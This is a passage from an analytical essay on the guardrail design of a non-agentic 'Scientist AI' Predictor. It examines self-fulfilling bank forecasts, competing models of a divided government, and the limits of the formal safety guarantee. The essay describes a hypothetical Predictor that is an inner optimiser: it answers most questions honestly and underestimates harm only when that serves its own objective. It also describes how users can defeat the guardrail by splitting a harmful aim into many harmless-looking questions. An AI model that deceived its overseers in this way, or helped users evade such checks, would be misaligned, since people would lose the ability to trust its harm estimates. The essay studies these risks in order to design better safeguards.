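The questions about Calder are harder to catch because no single answer needs to do much damage. Suppose α is 0.1 and each of 100 answers adds 0.05. The guardrail releases all of them. If the effects add up, they total 5, enough to raise the probability of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers can combine in this way, so their argument assumes a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers but leave the details for later. A budget for each user would not be enough if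 one user could open several accounts.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the predictor bar questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The rule's effect on questions about institutions would depend on whether firms and states count as agents. Counting them would block "Will Norvane raise its prices?" and most other questions about business and politics, but excluding them would allow questions about how a company would bankrupt Calder. Either way, users could get around the rule by asking what cement will cost in Calder's region in June. Another instance of the system, which would estimate the harm from answering, would then have to do most of the filtering.

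The formal guarantee in the 2026 paper covers only danger from the Predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to cause harm, as well as the safety of agents built on top of it. The user who wants to bankrupt Calder falls under both exclusions. The guardrail may still stop that user, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### When the institution reads the forecast

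A forecast can also do harm that nobody intends. Suppose a bank has a 3 per cent chance of failing this month, and depositors ignore any published forecast of up to 10 per cent. As the forecast rises from 10 to 50 per cent, more of them withdraw their money, and the bank's chance of failing rises in a straight line from 3 to 95 per cent. It stays at 95 per cent for any higher forecast.

| Published chance of failure | Chance of failure after publication |
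|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% |

Bengio and colleagues require a released forecast q to remain the Predictor's answer after it takes the effects of the release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Their example is a price forecast that moves the market. For the bank, three forecasts meet the condition: 3, 15.4 and 95 per cent. The Scaffold must choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm, which here is 3 per cent. The guardrail would also block the 95 per cent forecast, since its added risk is about 6.4. Choosing a forecast means choosing what happens to the bank, and in this design people write the rules for that choice.

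Sometimes no forecast meets the condition. Suppose a regulator rescues every bank with a published chance of failure above 20 per cent, and a rescue cuts the true chance from 40 per cent to 5. Any forecast up to 20 per cent is too low, and any higher one is too high. The Scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, which is 21 per cent if forecasts are in whole percentages. That forecast is 16 points too high and causes the rescue.

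Withholding a forecast can also be unsafe. Suppose one bank in a hundred is about to fail, and the system withholds its forecast for 80 per cent of failing banks and 2 per cent of sound ones. A depositor who knows this and sees no forecast should put the bank's chance of failing at about 29 per cent, which could start the run that the guardrail was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues state that their comparison assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding carries its own risks need separate analysis. Bank forecasts are probably one such case.

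Another approach in the 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if the answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. For the bank, the answer is 3 per cent. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a question must not contradict what the system knows, since conditioning on something impossible permits any answer. This could become a problem if banks and regulators used the system every day, because a world in which nobody read its forecasts would then differ greatly from the one in its records. Fornasiere and colleagues, who would use related questions during training, say that answering them accurately remains an open problem.

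### Crediting a divided government with one plan

The guardrail's estimates can only be as accurate as the world model behind them. Suppose a government has moved troops towards a neighbour's border, and a newspaper wants to publish the Predictor's estimate of the chance of an attack. If the government has a single plan, publication warns the neighbour and makes an attack less attractive. But if the army moved the troops and the president opposes a war, publication might frighten the neighbour into mobilising, which would strengthen the army's case for war. The invented figures below give the chance of war.

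| Model of the government | Nothing released | Forecast released |
|---|---|---|
| One government with one plan | 30% | 20% |
| Divided government | 4% | 12% |
| Average, with 80% weight on one plan | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| Average, with 20% weight on one plan | 9.2% | 13.6% |

Publishing the forecast reduces the average chance of war if the unitary-actor model has more than about 44 per cent of the weight, and increases it otherwise. If the government is divided but the Predictor gives the unitary-actor model 80 per cent of the weight, the guardrail will release a forecast that triples the risk. The Scaffold would find no warning in the guardrail's estimate, because the same Predictor produces both the forecast and the estimate of its effects. A second instance of the same system would probably make the same mistake.

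Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They measure safety against the posterior rather than the truth, and say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. It may well not reflect them for a secretive government, because few public documents would show that the president and the army disagreed, and news-event coding often removes the people from the documents that do.

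### Whether predicting planners creates a planner

A predictor of capable agents has to work out what they will do, so it may acquire some of their ability to plan. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the related danger of an inner optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. A Predictor that was an inner optimiser could answer most questions honestly and underestimate harm only when that served its objective.

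Bengio and colleagues reply that such a Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and that nothing in the training rewards it for doing so. Their theorem states that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, one would group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they fit the training target, then take the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C limits how much training can increase that share. As an example of how small R might be, suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1 per cent of comparable Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

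The paper calls the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a particularly poor assumption for institutions. A Predictor that wrongly believed "the regulator always blocks harmful mergers" could approve thousands of answers that helped one company take over an industry, and all those errors would come from one belief. This might count as an honest mistake, which the guarantee excludes, but the harm would be the same. The paper also concedes that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

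Another defence is that the Explainer must put the latent statements it relies on into words. If a forecast depended on an agent's plan, the plan should appear among those statements, where people could inspect it. Bengio and colleagues admit that beliefs the system cannot express in language could escape this check. They also do not want to start from an existing language model, which may have learned to imitate human goals. However, the short-term plan in the 2025 proposal is to build a guardrail by fine-tuning such a model, so the argument from training does not cover the version that would be built first.

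The Predictor could also reveal plans to its users, even though it has none of its own. If it can forecast how a capable state would disable a power grid, somebody who asks the right questions can extract a method from it. Its lack of goals doesn't prevent this, and LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor can predict whether an action violates a moral principle but does not care about the principle. The guardrail and restricted access are meant to address this risk. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough and that laws and treaties must also play a part.

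Another objection is that a system that never acts cannot reliably tell causes from correlations. Bengio and colleagues answer that it can propose informative experiments for people to run. This approach works better for chemistry than for institutions, because researchers cannot remove chief executives at random to measure the effect on their companies. A predictor of institutions would depend mostly on chance events in the historical record, such as the sudden deaths of executives, and its uncertainty should reflect how few such events there are.

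### Requirements for modelling institutions

None of these sources gives rules for modelling firms or states. The requirements below are inferences from the problems above, except where a source is cited.

Developers should keep the source of each statement. Bengio and colleagues already require this for communication acts, along with the venue and time. For institutions, the records should also include any forecast that the institution or its customers had read. If the system publishes a 95 per cent chance that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails, the next training data should include both the forecast and the failure. If the data included only the failure, the new Predictor would learn that the bank had been weak, when the forecast may have caused a run on it.

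The system should also hold several models of an institution at once. Bengio and colleagues want it to keep competing theories in general, but they admit that training can miss good ones because the system cannot try every possibility. They suggest giving it all existing scientific theories as candidates. Developers could similarly supply a unitary-actor model, a member model and a routine model for any important institution, so that the system considers all three even if it would not find them from the documents alone.

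Finally, the system should report when its models disagree. In the border example, the average chance of war if nothing is released is about 25 per cent, with most of the weight on a single plan. The average would be the same if two models both gave 25 per cent, but the newspaper's editor would have much less reason to find out who ordered the troops to move. A useful report would give each model's forecast and weight, and an observation that could distinguish them, such as whether the president has approved money for a long deployment.

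The guardrail could also use the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting an action if it probably violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. A similar test for institutions would withhold a forecast if any model with at least 10 per cent of the weight predicted a large increase in harm. This would protect against trusting the wrong model, but it could also block forecasts that would reduce harm on average. In the border example, with 80 per cent of the weight on a single plan, releasing the forecast would reduce the average chance of war from 24.8 to 18.4 per cent, but the test would still withhold it.
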